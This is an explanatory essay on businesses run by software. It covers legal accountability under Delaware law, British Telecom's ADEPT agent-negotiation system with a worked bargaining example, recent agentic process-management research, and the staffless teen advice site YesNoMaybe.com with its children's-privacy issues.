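# Businesses run by software: from agent-based process management to AI-managed companies, and who is accountable for them

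## What an autonomous business is and what it means to hold one accountable

In an autonomous business, software does the daily work, and sometimes the managing, with little or no human labour. Researchers, programmers and lawyers have proposed such businesses since the 1990s, and a few people have built them. For example, *Synthesizing an Autonomous Business out of Social Parts* (Flor, 2005) describes a "programmable autonomous business", a profitable company that consists wholly of software and has no employees or managers. A 2026 proposal in Delaware outlines an Artificial Intelligence Company, which an AI agent could manage.

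Writers disagree about how completely people must be absent from an autonomous business. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood*, by the law professor Carla Reyes (2021), defines autonomous businesses as "businesses operated entirely through computer code", yet its classification starts with ordinary corporations that have automated part of their work. *Autonomous Organizations*, by another law professor, Bayern, uses the term for organisations that can carry on without ongoing human involvement. A looser sense that allows some human involvement fits the facts better, because even in the businesses that Reyes classes as fully autonomous, people designed the code and still maintain and update it. This matters for accountability because any of those people might be to blame.

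### Operation, management and ownership

Software can take over three roles in a business. Operation is doing the work, management is deciding what work to do, and ownership is holding the assets and having final control.

A vending machine sells chocolate bars without a shopkeeper, but a person chooses what it sells, sets the prices, owns the machine and collects the money. Reyes calls this operational automation. Amazon's warehouse robots and a car dealer's website chatbot are more elaborate examples. A company that automates in this way still has its officers and board of directors.

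A pricing program does one part of a manager's job. A petrol station that uses one still has an owner and perhaps a cashier, but the program sets the prices. Uber's software likewise matches drivers with riders, as a dispatcher does at a taxi company, while a conventional board still runs Uber. Decisions of this kind can do harm that nobody ordered. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes experiments in which independent pricing algorithms arrived at prices above the competitive level, and points to real-world evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017.

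Ownership is the hardest role to imagine software filling, because people expect every asset to belong to someone. Reyes gives the example of the Plantoid, a metal sculpture that stands in a public place and has its own cryptocurrency wallet. Passers-by who like it can send it money. Programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers keep) hold the money and, once there is enough, invite artists to propose a new sculpture. People still pick the winning proposal and build the sculpture, but no human owns a Plantoid, and its wallet is in effect a small fund that no person controls.

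A business can hand over any of these roles without the others, or all of them one at a time. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined the whole sequence in a 1986 story that Reyes retells. Rupert Personless and his partners set up a company to make widgets. It grows and goes public, the founders retire, and professional managers take charge. Eventually the company buys back all its shares, fires all its employees and transfers the managers' powers to computers. Dan-Cohen argued that very little would change in law. Personless Corporation could still enforce its contracts and property rights, and would still have to keep its side of a bargain.

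Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, explained firms as a way to save the costs of using markets, such as finding out prices and negotiating a separate contract for every exchange. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to do this work very cheaply. Firms might then shrink, as *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues, or grow, because agents could also make coordination inside a firm cheaper, as Hadfield and Koh point out. Either way, as *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out, somebody still has to defend the result and take responsibility for it, and comparing costs does not settle who that should be.

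### Companies, owners and agents in law

A legal person is anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Every human being and every company is a legal person, so a legal person doesn't need to have a mind. One kind of company is the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible US form that its owners, called members, govern mainly through a private contract called the operating agreement. In Delaware, an LLC comes into existence when someone files a short certificate with the state. The Delaware Code requires the certificate to give the company's name, its registered office, and the name and address of a registered agent who accepts legal papers for it. It does not require the owners' names.

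Software has no such standing of its own. Hadfield and Koh discuss granting it to AI agents as one possible route to accountability, and they note that the agents would then need assets in their own names that a court could seize.

Most companies also come with limited liability, the rule that owners normally lose only what they put in, whatever the company owes. The Delaware Code's *Liability to third parties* (2023) extends this protection to an LLC's managers as well as its members, and it covers claims for injuries as well as unpaid bills. It only protects them from owing the company's debts "solely by reason of" being a member or manager, so a manager who personally injures someone is still liable for that injury.

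A recent Delaware case, *Brola v. Lundgren* (Will, 2025), shows the difference. One of the two owners of a small corporation sexually harassed two employees, who sued in New York and won judgments totaling over $1.8 million: about $1.35 million against the company and the man jointly, and over $235,000 against each of them separately. Being an owner and director did not shield him from liability for his own conduct.

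A company cannot sign a document or serve a customer itself, so it acts through legal agents. A legal agent is a person with authority to act for another, the principal, and what the agent agrees to within that authority binds the principal. The authority can be actual, because the principal gave it, or apparent, because the principal led outsiders to reasonably believe the agent had it. A shop assistant's sale of a kettle binds the shop even if the manager had told the assistant that morning to stop selling kettles, because the customer had no way to know. The assistant's sale of the shop building would not bind the shop, because a buyer could not reasonably believe the assistant had authority to sell it. An employer also usually has to pay for harm an employee carelessly causes in the course of the job.

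A software agent is a program that pursues goals and chooses its own steps. Calling it an agent does not make it one in law. Hadfield and Koh doubt that the old rules for legal agents will transfer neatly, because people are starting to give AI agents instructions as general as "go make $1 million", and it is unclear how reliably users will be able to limit what the agents do next.

Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The Digital Media Law Project's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* describes such cases as extreme and rare. They normally involve one owner, or a small group, who dominates the company, but domination is not enough without some further abuse, the classic example being fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* concerned a parent company whose subsidiary had run a polluting plant. A lower court had refused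 to pierce the veil because the two companies had kept separate identities and the parent had not used the subsidiary to commit fraud. The Supreme Court confirmed that the parent could be liable for the subsidiary's acts only where the law allowed a court to pierce the veil. So a person who sets up a company, puts software in charge and stops being involved does not become liable for its debts simply because they were its only owner.

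Much of this subject concerns Delaware because a U.S. company's internal affairs follow the law of the state that formed it, wherever it has its offices. Internal affairs are relations among the company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders, including who may manage it and what duties the managers owe. *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, traces the rule to the 1860s and reports that every state follows some version of it. Founders can therefore choose which state's law governs these relations, and they mostly choose Delaware's. Two million entities have their legal home in this state of about a million people, including 67 percent of the Fortune 500, although only one Fortune 500 company has its headquarters there. By 2022 Delaware drew more than 28 percent of its net revenue from this business, which gives it a strong reason to keep founders and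 executives happy.

In principle, then, a single state that lets software manage companies could supply such companies to the whole country. But the rule covers less than it once did. Courts now treat it as a presumption, and *Dormancy and Delaware* describes how other bodies of law took over the protection of employees and creditors. In the harassment case, the other owner had asked the Delaware court to make the harasser compensate the company, arguing that harassment breached his duty of loyalty to it. Will rejected this argument because the harassment was not an internal affair, and the law of the place of injury often governs what managers do to employees. Similarly, a customer in Ohio burned by a Delaware company's product would usually sue under Ohio injury law, but Delaware law would usually determine whether she could reach the owners' personal money.

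### Four questions and a shop

Holding a business accountable for a harm requires answering four questions. Can the victim identify the responsible party? Who could have prevented or stopped the harm? Whom does the law hold responsible? Is there money to compensate the victim? These questions are easiest to understand in an ordinary business run by people.

Suppose a woman owns a small shop through an LLC and employs one clerk. The shop sells electric heaters. The manufacturer writes to warn her that one batch can catch fire. She reads the letter, decides she can't afford to lose the stock, and tells the clerk, who knows nothing of the warning, to keep selling the heaters. A heater from the batch sets fire to a customer's kitchen and injures him. His losses come to $400,000.

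The customer can find someone to sue in a few minutes. The company's name is on the receipt, and the state's records give an address for legal papers. The records may not show who owns the company, but he met the owner at the till. Much of commerce depends on this kind of routine identification. Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity is an invention that spread as people began to trade with strangers. They wrote in 2025 that AI agents still had no equivalent.

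The manufacturer could have prevented the harm by making a safer heater. The owner could have taken the batch off the shelf on the day the letter came, and after the first fire she could still telephone everyone who had bought one. The clerk was the last person to handle the heater and had no reason to suspect it. The clerk was closer to the harm, but the owner was better able to prevent it because she had both the warning and the power to act on it. In a shop that software manages, the warning might arrive in an inbox that no person reads.

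The law's answer partly overlaps with this one. The company is responsible, since it sold the heater through its clerk. Many US states make a shop pay for injuries from a defective product even if the shop took every care. Others protect retailers who had no part in the defect, though that protection is unlikely to help a shop that knew of the danger. The manufacturer is responsible too. The owner does not owe the company's debts merely because she owns it, but she may well be liable in her own right for ordering the sale of heaters she knew to be dangerous. Hadfield and Koh observe, however, that product liability has exceptions for harm that comes from a consumer's unforeseeable behaviour or from an outside cause the seller could not have foreseen, so the customer's case would be much weaker if he had rewired the heater himself. More generally, they write, few legal systems hold people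 liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. That should worry anyone who plans to rely on existing law for autonomous businesses, because a person who sets up a business and leaves it to software may be able to say truthfully that they did not foresee its later conduct and could not control it.

Even if the customer wins, the shop may be unable to pay him. Suppose it has $30,000 in the bank and has let its insurance lapse. It is then close to what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay what a court awards, so the threat of an award does little to deter it. The customer will seek payment from the manufacturer, which probably has insurance. He will also try to prove the owner's personal fault, or ask the court to pierce the veil, perhaps arguing that she never gave the company enough money to meet the claims a shop should expect. If the manufacturer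 has gone bankrupt and those attempts fail, he may collect only $30,000 of the $400,000, even if he knows exactly who sold him the heater, proves that the owner could have prevented the fire, and wins his case against her company.

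## ADEPT: software agents that prepared British Telecom's customer quotes

In the 1990s, British Telecom (BT) Laboratories, ICI Engineering, Loughborough University and Queen Mary and Westfield College built ADEPT (Advanced Decision Environment for Process Tasks), a system in which programs negotiated over who would do a company's work. They used it to build a prototype for BT that organised the preparation of price quotes for customers who wanted a network installed. The programs settled which department would do each piece of work, when, and on what terms. People still designed the networks and checked that they were legal. ADEPT therefore took over part of BT's management but left much of the operation to humans.

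### What workflow systems required

Companies already had software that passed work from one person to the next. These workflow systems hold a description of a business process, including every task, the order of the tasks and the conditions for taking one path instead of another. A central program, the engine, carries out the process. An insurance claim might go to a clerk, then to an assessor if it exceeds a certain sum, then to payments. Workflow systems suit repetitive work, and banks used them for high-volume transactions. *Autonomous Agents for Business Process Management* (Jennings, Norman and colleagues, 2000) cites a 1992 estimate that put the market at $2.5 billion.

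The engine can handle a problem, such as the assessor falling ill, only if a designer has drawn a path for it in advance. Someone also has to decide beforehand how many people and machines each stage will need, because the engine does not manage them. Jennings and colleagues had in mind processes with hundreds of activities, spread over several departments and sometimes several companies, and thought it impossible to describe such processes completely. They proposed leaving many of the decisions until the work was under way. Each main activity would belong to a software agent that was responsible for getting it done and could choose how.

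### Agencies and agreements

ADEPT divides work into services, such as vetting a customer or designing a network. The simplest service is a task, a single step that a person or a program carries out. Programmers build larger services out of tasks by stating which must run in order, which may run at the same time, and what counts as success. The network design service, for instance, includes a survey of the customer's site only if an earlier step has found that one is needed. It succeeds if the design and any necessary survey both succeed.

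In ADEPT, an agency corresponds to a department. It has one responsible agent, the tasks this agent can run, and sometimes smaller agencies inside it. Outsiders deal only with the responsible agent. BT's surveyors belonged to its design department, so the surveyors' agent sat inside the design agency and took requests only from the design agent. *Agent-Based Business Process Management*, an earlier account of the project by Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, explains that such a subagency is not allowed to refuse a request outright, but it can bargain over the conditions.

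Agents at the same level have no such duty to each other. BT's sales department had no authority over the legal department, which decided how many lawyers would work on quotes. The ADEPT team wanted software that fitted the company's existing structure, so they gave the agents the same independence. An agent that needs something from a peer has to reach an agreement with it, and the peer can refuse.

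A successful negotiation produces a service level agreement, which the team modelled closely on commercial contracts. Jennings and colleagues print one between the agents for customer services and design. Customer services may request a network design and costing between 9:00 and 18:00, up to 35 times. Each job may take at most 320 minutes and costs 35, and the design agent incurs a penalty of 30 for every violation. Customer services must supply a profile of the customer and receives a quote in return. Agreements about other services could include further terms, such as quality. Some agreements covered a single job, while others let the client use the service repeatedly so that the agents did not have to renegotiate something every quote required.

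Before bargaining begins, a programmer sets each agent's reservation values, which are the limits on what it can accept. The agent for customer handling in London could pay between £1 and £20 to have a customer vetted, and one outside vetting firm had a minimum price of £3. Neither side has access to the other's limits, so neither can determine at the outset whether a deal is possible.

The messages follow a fixed order. The agent that needs a service, called the client, asks another agent, called the server, whether it can provide it. If the server says yes, the client proposes a complete agreement, which the server can accept, reject or answer with a counter-proposal. Counter-proposals can go back and forth many times. An acceptance is provisional until the other side confirms it, and the other side may deny it instead. So if a client is bargaining with three vetting firms at once and two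 accept, it can confirm one and deny the other.

Each agent uses three modules to meet its agreements. The interaction management module negotiates, the situation assessment module manages the schedule, and the service execution module starts and monitors tasks. If a network designer goes home ill mid-job, the execution module detects the failure and reports it to the assessment module, which looks for another designer or a later slot that still meets the agreement. If it finds neither, the interaction module tries to renegotiate with the client before the deadline, and may accept a penalty in exchange for new terms. If the client refuses, the service fails and the design agency owes the penalty in the original agreement. Jennings and colleagues note that ADEPT did not yet handle the payment or legal enforcement of penalties.

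### One negotiation in numbers

*Implementing a Business Process Management System Using ADEPT* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2000), a companion paper, works through a negotiation between two parts of BT, each represented by a software agent. Customer handling in London needs network designs, and the network design department is the only supplier. The agents bargain over the price, the number of designs and the penalty for breaking the agreement. The London agent can accept a price of 10 to 20, between 2 and 7 designs, and a penalty of 2 to 5. The design agent can accept a price of 18 to 30, between 1 and 3 designs, and a penalty of 0 to 3. A deal is therefore possible only at a price of 18 to 20, for two or three designs, with a penalty of 2 to 3.

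London has eight units of time in which to agree, and it concedes by the clock. The share of its range that it has given up by time *t* is

$$\alpha(t) = k + (1-k)\left(\frac{t}{t_{\max}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *k* is the share it gives up in its opening offer, *t*<sub>max</sub> is the deadline, and β sets how early the concessions come. London uses *k* = 0.5 and β = 5. At time 0 it has conceded half its range, so it offers a price halfway between 10 and 20, which is 15. At time 2 the share is 0.5 + 0.5 × (2/8)<sup>1/5</sup>, or about 0.88, and its offer rises to 18.78. At the deadline it would offer its limit of 20.

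The design agent can be tougher because London has no alternative to it. It copies London's behaviour on price and volume. When London raises its offer from 15 to 18.78, the design agent lowers its own price in the same ratio, from 27.60 to 22.03. It also concedes as time passes, but only on the penalty, which counts for less in its scoring.

To score an offer, an agent rates each term from 0 (the agent's limit) to 1 (its ideal), weights the ratings by importance and adds them up. For London, price has half the weight and the other two terms have a quarter each. A term outside the agent's limits gets −100, which in practice rules the offer out. An agent accepts an offer that scores at least as high as the one it was about to send.

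| Offer | From | Price | Designs | Penalty | Score for the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London | 15.00 | 4.50 | 3.50 | −100 |
| 2 | Design | 27.60 | 1.40 | 2.49 | −74.95 |
| 3 | London | 18.78 | 2.60 | 2.36 | 0.15 |
| 4 | Design | 22.03 | 2.42 | 2.73 | −49.92 |
| 5 | London | 19.35 | 2.32 | 2.19 | 0.23 |

The third offer is within the design agent's limits, but the agent keeps bargaining because its own next offer would score higher, at 0.27. It accepts the fifth offer, which scores 0.23, because its next counter-offer would score only 0.18. London ends up with 0.065, barely better than its limits. When Jennings and colleagues gave both agents a deadline of 15 and had them concede less at the start, the bargaining took twelve time steps instead of six.

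Both departments belong to BT, so the price only moves money from one BT budget to another. The number of designs affects customers more. The design department could have gone up to three and London would ideally have had seven, but they settled on about 2.3 (the example allows fractions of a design). The result followed from limits, weights and a deadline that people had set earlier without considering this case, and no manager weighed London's customers against the design department's other work.

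### The quote process and the people in it

BT's real procedure for producing a quote had 38 tasks and nine branching points. Jennings and colleagues describe a simplified version. After a customer contacts the sales department, an outside firm vets the customer while BT staff find out what the customer needs. A customer who fails the vetting gets no quote. If a standard product will do, BT can quote at once from previous examples. For a bespoke network, customer handling analyses the requirements while the legal department checks that the proposed service is lawful. Sending unauthorised encrypted messages across France, for instance, was illegal. A surveyor may then visit the site before a designer draws up the network. Finally, BT works out the cost and informs the customer.

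Nine agents managed the quoting process. Six represented parts of BT: sales, customer handling in London and in Edinburgh, network design, the legal service and the surveyors. The other three represented competing vetting firms.

People still did roughly half the tasks. Lawyers gave the legal advice, surveyors visited the premises and engineers designed the networks, while software priced standard products and delivered the final quote. The team could have given every lawyer and surveyor a personal agent but chose to represent them as tasks, partly because departments such as surveying already had systems for assigning jobs to individuals. An employee who was off sick dropped off the agent's list of resources. Jennings and colleagues worried about how employees would experience the system. They observed that professionals often want to tell a system to postpone a task or to hurry another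 department along, and the interface had to make it clear that the agents were "the servants of the human users".

The project provides weaker evidence than its detail suggests. In *Autonomous Agents for Business Process Management*, Jennings and colleagues report experiments in which the negotiations reached agreement in most circumstances, with an acceptable amount of computing and communication. They had rejected the standard models of game theory, most of which assume that each bargainer knows the other's preferences, and used rules of thumb drawn from studies of human negotiation. As a result, the system's behaviour was hard to predict, and the BT application needed a good deal of fine-tuning. In the companion paper, Jennings and colleagues concede that their case for ADEPT over conventional software is qualitative, because building a realistic system to compare it with would have taken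 several person-years. They did not measure whether quotes became faster, cheaper or more accurate. A modified version was due to enter field trials at BT the following year.

### Agility and its price

The team claimed that agents made a business process more agile, meaning that a company could add a new service with little effect on existing agents. The firms that vetted customers provide a fair test of this claim. London's customer-handling agent needed a credit limit for each customer and a measure of confidence in it, whereas Edinburgh's needed only to know whether the customer's credit was acceptable. Two of the firms could supply either, but the third, Customer Check Ltd, gave only a yes or a no.

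In the worked example, the agents settle this among themselves. London bargains with two firms at once and chooses the one with the shortest deadline, which has conceded the most. The rejected firm then accepts Edinburgh's latest offer. Nobody had to draw these paths in advance or redraw the process to add Customer Check, which supports the claim. But Customer Check could not sell to London at all, because London needs a credit limit and a yes cannot be translated into one. A new service is easy to add only if the agents that would buy it can already use its results. Someone has to write the translations between departments' ways of recording information, and Jennings and colleagues call that work complex and time-consuming.

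They also admit two general drawbacks. Agents give "a more fragmented view of the process", and they make it harder to guarantee limits on the whole process, such as a total time or budget. Suppose the London agent has promised sales a quote within 540 minutes, and vetting and legal advice have already used 250. It now needs a design within 290 minutes, but the design agent is a peer and may refuse to promise one in under 320. The London agent can ask sales for more time or accept a penalty, but it cannot make the design agent put this customer first. In a fixed workflow, a planner could have added up the time for each stage beforehand and assigned enough staff to meet the limit, although staff illness could still have upset the plan.

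The team's remedy for missed limits was to tune the agents' bargaining carefully, which can make agreement more likely but can't guarantee it. To address the fragmented view, they built a visualizer, an extra agent that collects reports from the others. It shows office staff a diagram of the whole process that changes colour as work advances, and shows programmers the individual messages. The team had not finished the version for managers, who are responsible for the process from end to end. The trade looks sensible for bespoke networks, where the path is unpredictable, but standard products gain little from it.

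### After a bad quote

If BT quoted £40,000 for a network that would cost it £70,000 to build, because the design left out a second building, an investigator would have good records by the standards of most offices. Each agent keeps its agreements and the history of its negotiations, and the visualizer stores the messages it receives and can replay them. The investigator could find out which department decided that no survey was necessary, what information the design agent received, which terms it had agreed to and when it delivered.

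These records may not show a breach. A design delivered within 320 minutes satisfies an agreement like the sample even if the design is wrong, so no penalty is due. A term on quality would help only if someone had defined quality in a way that covers missing buildings. The records also don't cover what happens within a task. ADEPT treats designing a network as a single step and does not record the engineer's reasoning, so the investigator would have to ask the engineer why the second building disappeared.

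Even if a penalty fell due, one BT department would only be paying another. This might make the design department more careful, but it would not compensate a customer who had suffered a loss. A penalty owed by one of the vetting firms would be a claim against a separate company, and ADEPT left it to people to enforce such claims.

Jennings and colleagues asked "who should be blamed" if the system produces a bad result, and compared this to the older question of who is responsible when a medical expert system gets a diagnosis wrong. They proposed better tracing, with agents that store what they did and why. Tracing helps BT find its mistake but does not determine which of its people should answer for it. The candidates include the engineer, the manager who set the design agent's limits and the programmer who tuned its tactics.

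The customer approached BT's sales department, received BT's quote and would sign any contract with BT. The agents' agreements with each other were internal to BT, and the customer never saw them. Any dispute would be with a large, solvent company, under the ordinary rules on a company's liability for its software.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Researchers returned to these problems once large language models renewed interest in software agents. Earlier projects such as ADEPT used agents to run business processes. According to *Agentic Business Process Management*, an interview study by Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025), the new field also uses process management methods to keep agents under control.

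*Agentic Business Process Management*, a research manifesto by Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), keeps much of ADEPT's design. Its agents have their own goals, see only part of the process and coordinate by exchanging messages. In its running example, a buyer's agent asks suppliers' agents for quotes and chooses among them. The main addition is the frame, a set of rules that limits what agents may do but lets them act freely within those limits. For example, a university that rejects late assignments could instruct an agent to look up the student, record the rejection and send an email, in that order. With a frame, the university might instead only forbid the agent to delete the assignment without telling the student, and let the agent choose the steps.

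Frames can apply to a whole process as well as to one agent, and ADEPT was weak at the level of the whole process. Calvanese and colleagues suggest dividing an overall spending limit into limits for individual agents. They also describe a purchasing process in which every order must go through a central system that requires approval by two people. Such a system could block an order even if the agents had agreed on it. Such controls bring back some of the rigidity that ADEPT set out to remove. For example, five agents with £2,000 each can never spend more than £10,000 together, but one may run out while another has money to spare. The manifesto is a research programme, and the unsolved problems it lists include how to write frames down and how to enforce them on the data that large organisations actually have.

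*Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) takes a different approach to the fragmented view. It proposes building on process mining, which reconstructs how work actually flows through an organisation from its computer logs. Agents could use the results to detect the state of a process and improve it. The proposed systems would handle processes ranging from those driven by people to fully autonomous ones.

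Agents' decisions have become harder to explain. ADEPT's agents bargained by explicit rules and formulas, so anyone with London's settings can work out why it offered 18.78. Language models provide no such calculation, and their output can vary from one run to the next. Calvanese and colleagues want agents to explain their behaviour, so that people can assign responsibility after a failure. But an explanation that a language model writes afterwards may not describe what produced the decision. An independent log of what the agent received and did is better evidence, though it shows less about why the agent did it. Calvanese and colleagues also expect agents to revise the process itself as they learn from past cases. ADEPT's agents could change their bargaining strategy in the middle of a negotiation, but people wrote the descriptions of the services. If agents rewrite those descriptions too,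 anyone investigating a mistake will first have to find out which version of the process was in force at the time.

Human oversight in ADEPT took almost no extra effort. A lawyer and an engineer worked on every bespoke quote because no program could do their jobs, and either might notice a mistake. Language-model agents can attempt both the legal check and the design, so a company that wants a person to review the result has to add that step deliberately. The 22 practitioners whom Vu and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted such a review. They would let agents handle low-risk work such as preparing data, keep people in charge of critical decisions, and give agents more freedom gradually as trust grew. They asked for audit logs with summaries for managers and enough technical detail to reverse a change. One would not let agents install new applications or alter source systems by themselves.

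The 22 interviewees were describing expectations, since none had yet worked with such agents, and most came from large multinationals. They held developers, business leaders and the organisation that deploys the agents responsible, but placed ultimate responsibility on the organisation. If something went wrong, the first people to call would be the application's owner and its key users, and some interviewees suggested a dedicated team, all of which presupposes a company with staff.

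## YesNoMaybe.com: a website that ran as a business without employees

Unlike ADEPT, which left the skilled work of preparing a quote to British Telecom's lawyers and engineers, YesNoMaybe.com had no such staff. The site, an advice forum for teenagers, opened in February 2000. Nick Flor, a business professor at the University of New Mexico, developed it for Mental Systems, Inc., and made it his main example of a programmable autonomous business. In *An analysis of the design of a programmable autonomous business*, Flor (2003) claimed that such a business can run profitably "without any human involvement" once someone has developed it. In his 2005 paper, he claimed only that it needs no employees or managers. This weaker claim is more plausible, because the forum depended on its users' unpaid work.

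Those users posted questions in ten categories, such as "Questions for Girls" and "Questions for Guys", and other users replied. Anyone could read the results for free. Over 60,000 people registered in the first four years or so, and they wrote more than 300,000 posts. In a poll of over 700 users, 80% were female, 96% were eighteen or younger, and 62% were under sixteen.

### Who passes what to whom

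Flor wanted to know how a site with nobody guiding it could do everything a business has to do. He borrowed a method from distributed cognition, a branch of cognitive science that studies how people think with the help of tools and each other. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper, for example, keeps the times tables in memory and the intermediate results on the page, so a researcher who looked only at the person's memory would miss part of the calculation. Edwin Hutchins and others had studied ship navigation and airline cockpits this way. Flor applied the method to a business by charting who passes what information to whom.

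One of Flor's charts shows a single discussion. On 17 April a user he calls Pebbles wrote that a good friend had asked her out at a school dance, and that she had said yes but was having second thoughts. Six users replied over the next twelve days. Flor drew an arrow from Pebbles to the website for her message, arrows from the website to the six people who read it, and more arrows for their replies. He then removed the names and dates, which left a general pattern in which one person sends in a topic, several others receive it and send back opinions, and the software stores the whole exchange.

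He made similar charts for reading, advertisements and two games on the site, and matched the results to five functions of a conventional business.

| Function | Conventional business | YesNoMaybe.com |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Suppliers deliver raw materials for money | Users post questions and advice for free |
| Production | Paid workers turn materials into goods | Software stores the postings and groups them into discussions |
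| Consumption | Customers order the goods | Visitors read the discussions |
| Income | Customers pay | Advertisers pay for banners |
| Advertising | The business pays media firms | Users send game results to their friends |

Flor compared the site to an ant colony, in which no single ant knows that it is helping to build a bridge. The teenagers were asking for help, reading about other people's problems and gossiping, none of which is commerce. These activities formed a business partly because the software kept a record of conversations that would otherwise have vanished, and partly because of how Flor laid out the pages. A page could show a discussion, banners above and below a posting, a form for replying, and links to the games. At any moment, a reader could take on a job that a manager would assign in an ordinary company, by giving advice, clicking on a banner that earned the site some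 money, or recruiting a friend.

Flor found the same core in the auction site eBay, the online diary service Xanga and HotOrNot, where users rated each other's photographs. On each site, some users contribute an item, others respond with bids, comments or votes, and the rest only watch. Flor called this arrangement a symbol engine and suggested that developers could add different kinds of advertising and income to it. For instance, a forum where people help each other with faulty electronics could work like the one for teenagers.

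### Users instead of staff

It is easy to see why people asked questions on the site, since one posting could bring several answers, and why they read other people's questions. Flor, Coulson and Maglio (2006), in *Schema blending and stable structure in online social systems*, count about 106 page views for every posting and point out that online eavesdroppers have little chance of getting caught. It is less clear why anyone would spend time advising a stranger for nothing.

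The site listed unanswered questions among the finished discussions and put a reply form under each one. Flor and colleagues argue that, as a result, some people who had come only to read ended up answering, so the site did not have to attract helpers. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by moving the unanswered questions to a separate page and checking whether replies fell.

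Most of the labour in this business was human, and the design worked financially because users did it unpaid. If each posting took two minutes, 300,000 postings took 10,000 hours, or about 2,500 hours a year over four years. The site's entire revenue in the year to August 2003, $1,841, would have paid the users about 74 cents an hour. They may have thought the exchange fair, since they got advice, company and entertainment in return.

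Users also did the advertising. The site bought no publicity, and apart from a listing in a web directory, it did not appear in the top search engines for common terms such as "teens". New users came by word of mouth and through the two games. In the compatibility game, a user typed in two names and received three scores with an explanation. The user could then email the report to a friend, not knowing that the email would include only the scores. The friend had to visit the site and use the program to get the explanations. The other game, the "love detective", worked on similar principles.

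Flor measured the response rate by comparing the addresses that received these emails with those of people who later registered. The rate was 14.46% for the compatibility game and 30.22% for the love detective, against about 2% for typical direct mail. That comparison favours the games, because their emails came from a friend, whereas direct mail usually comes from an unfamiliar company. Flor does not report how many emails users sent, so readers cannot tell how many of the site's 1,031 new users a month came from the games.

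### A 923% return on fifteen dollars

The advertisers paid in three ways. Some paid each time a banner appeared, some paid when a user clicked on it, and some paid only if the user also filled in a contact form. In the site's first quarter, when companies had large budgets for internet advertising, this brought in about $9,500 a month. From September 2002 to August 2003 the average was $153.43, with monthly figures between $44.76 and $335.79. The only expense Flor lists is a fixed hosting fee of $15 a month. His "profitability index" of 923% is the profit divided by the expenses:

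$$\frac{153.43 - 15}{15} \approx 9.23 = 923\%$$

The percentage is high because the expenses are low. The year's profit was about $1,661, not counting Flor's time as an expense. At $50 an hour, 34 hours of maintenance would have used up that profit. Someone also had to make arrangements with advertisers and put their code on the pages, and Flor does not say how much of this work continued after the launch. Revenue in the first quarter was about $28,500, more than the site would earn in fifteen years at the later rate.

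The site outlasted the dot-com crash of 2000, which destroyed many better-funded companies, and its low running costs probably helped. But Flor studied only one small success, which he had built himself. He mentions that many promising businesses of the same type collapsed in the crash, but he did not examine any of them. If some had the same structure of askers, repliers and readers, that structure cannot explain why his site survived and they did not. His evidence shows that a business like this can exist, but not how to build one.

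### eBay without its staff

Flor makes a much bigger claim about eBay, that it could keep attracting customers and earning money even if it fired every employee. He cites a joke from its management that "a monkey could drive this train". In the later paper, Flor and colleagues concede that some of these companies employ support staff, but maintain that they could conceivably manage without them.

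If eBay had dismissed all its employees, its auctions would probably have continued at first, but no one would have been left to settle disputes. Suppose a buyer pays $400 for a camera and receives a box of newspaper, while the seller insists that he posted the camera. The site's records show the bids and the price, but not what was in the box. A fixed refund rule would invite fraud, by buyers if it always granted refunds and by sellers if it never did. Flor's analysis of eBay covers the item, the bids and the bid history, but not the exchange of goods and money after the auction, when most of the trouble would start. YesNoMaybe.com is a poor guide to this problem because its users did not buy anything from each other.

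### Children's personal information

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (1999) took effect on 21 April 2000, about two months after the forum opened. It required websites aimed at children under thirteen to notify parents and get their consent before collecting a child's personal information. Letting a child post such information on a public message board counted as collecting it. A website for a general audience had these duties only if it actually knew that a user was under thirteen.

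A site without staff has nobody to read its users' messages, and the FTC expected that operators who did not monitor a chat room would usually lack the knowledge needed for its children's privacy rule to apply. Its later guidance, *Frequently Asked Questions about the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, discusses a child who announces his age in a chat room on a general-audience site. If nobody in the organisation sees the message or hears about it, the rule does not apply. If an employee sees it, the company should delete the child's personal information, and then either ask for a parent's email address to seek consent or try to block the child from returning. So a company could limit its duties by having nobody read the messages, even though the FTC considered open chat rooms and bulletin boards the most serious safety risk for children, who could talk freely to strangers there.

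It is unclear how far the rule applied to YesNoMaybe.com, because Flor does not report how many users were under thirteen or whether the registration form asked for their age. The subject of teenage romance suggests an older audience, but the FTC also considered a site's language, its advertisements and evidence about its visitors' ages when deciding whether it was aimed at children. The agency advised sites for teenagers to at least identify visitors under thirteen, for example by asking for a birth year. Software could do this and automatically delete the younger visitors' details, so a company could comply without employees as long as someone knew about the rule and changed the program. Mental Systems also knew some of what users wrote, since Flor read and reprinted discussions for his research. If he had read a post in which a twelve-year-old gave her age, the company might well have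 had actual knowledge of a user under thirteen.

The games may have caused a separate problem. According to the FTC, a site could let children send electronic postcards without involving their parents if it deleted the email address as soon as the card was sent. If it kept the address longer, it had to notify the parents and let them opt out. Flor could calculate his response rates only by keeping recipients' addresses and comparing them with later registrations. If the rule covered any of the senders, the site probably owed their parents a notice, and Flor does not mention one. The maximum penalty was $11,000 per violation, or about six years of the site's revenue.

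Xanga, a larger site that Flor also lists as an autonomous business, had about 25 million accounts in 2005. It told children under thirteen that they could not join, but its software opened accounts for them even when they entered a birth date that showed they were too young. The FTC counted 1.7 million such accounts over five years. It brought a case against the company and its two founders, Marc Ginsburg and John Hiler, although software had opened the accounts. In September 2006 they agreed to pay $1 million to settle, then the largest penalty under the children's privacy law. MediaPost's *Xanga Fined $1M For Marketing To Minors* quotes a further accusation, that Xanga had offered advertisers banner space targeted by the children's age, location and sex, and had sold it at least twice.

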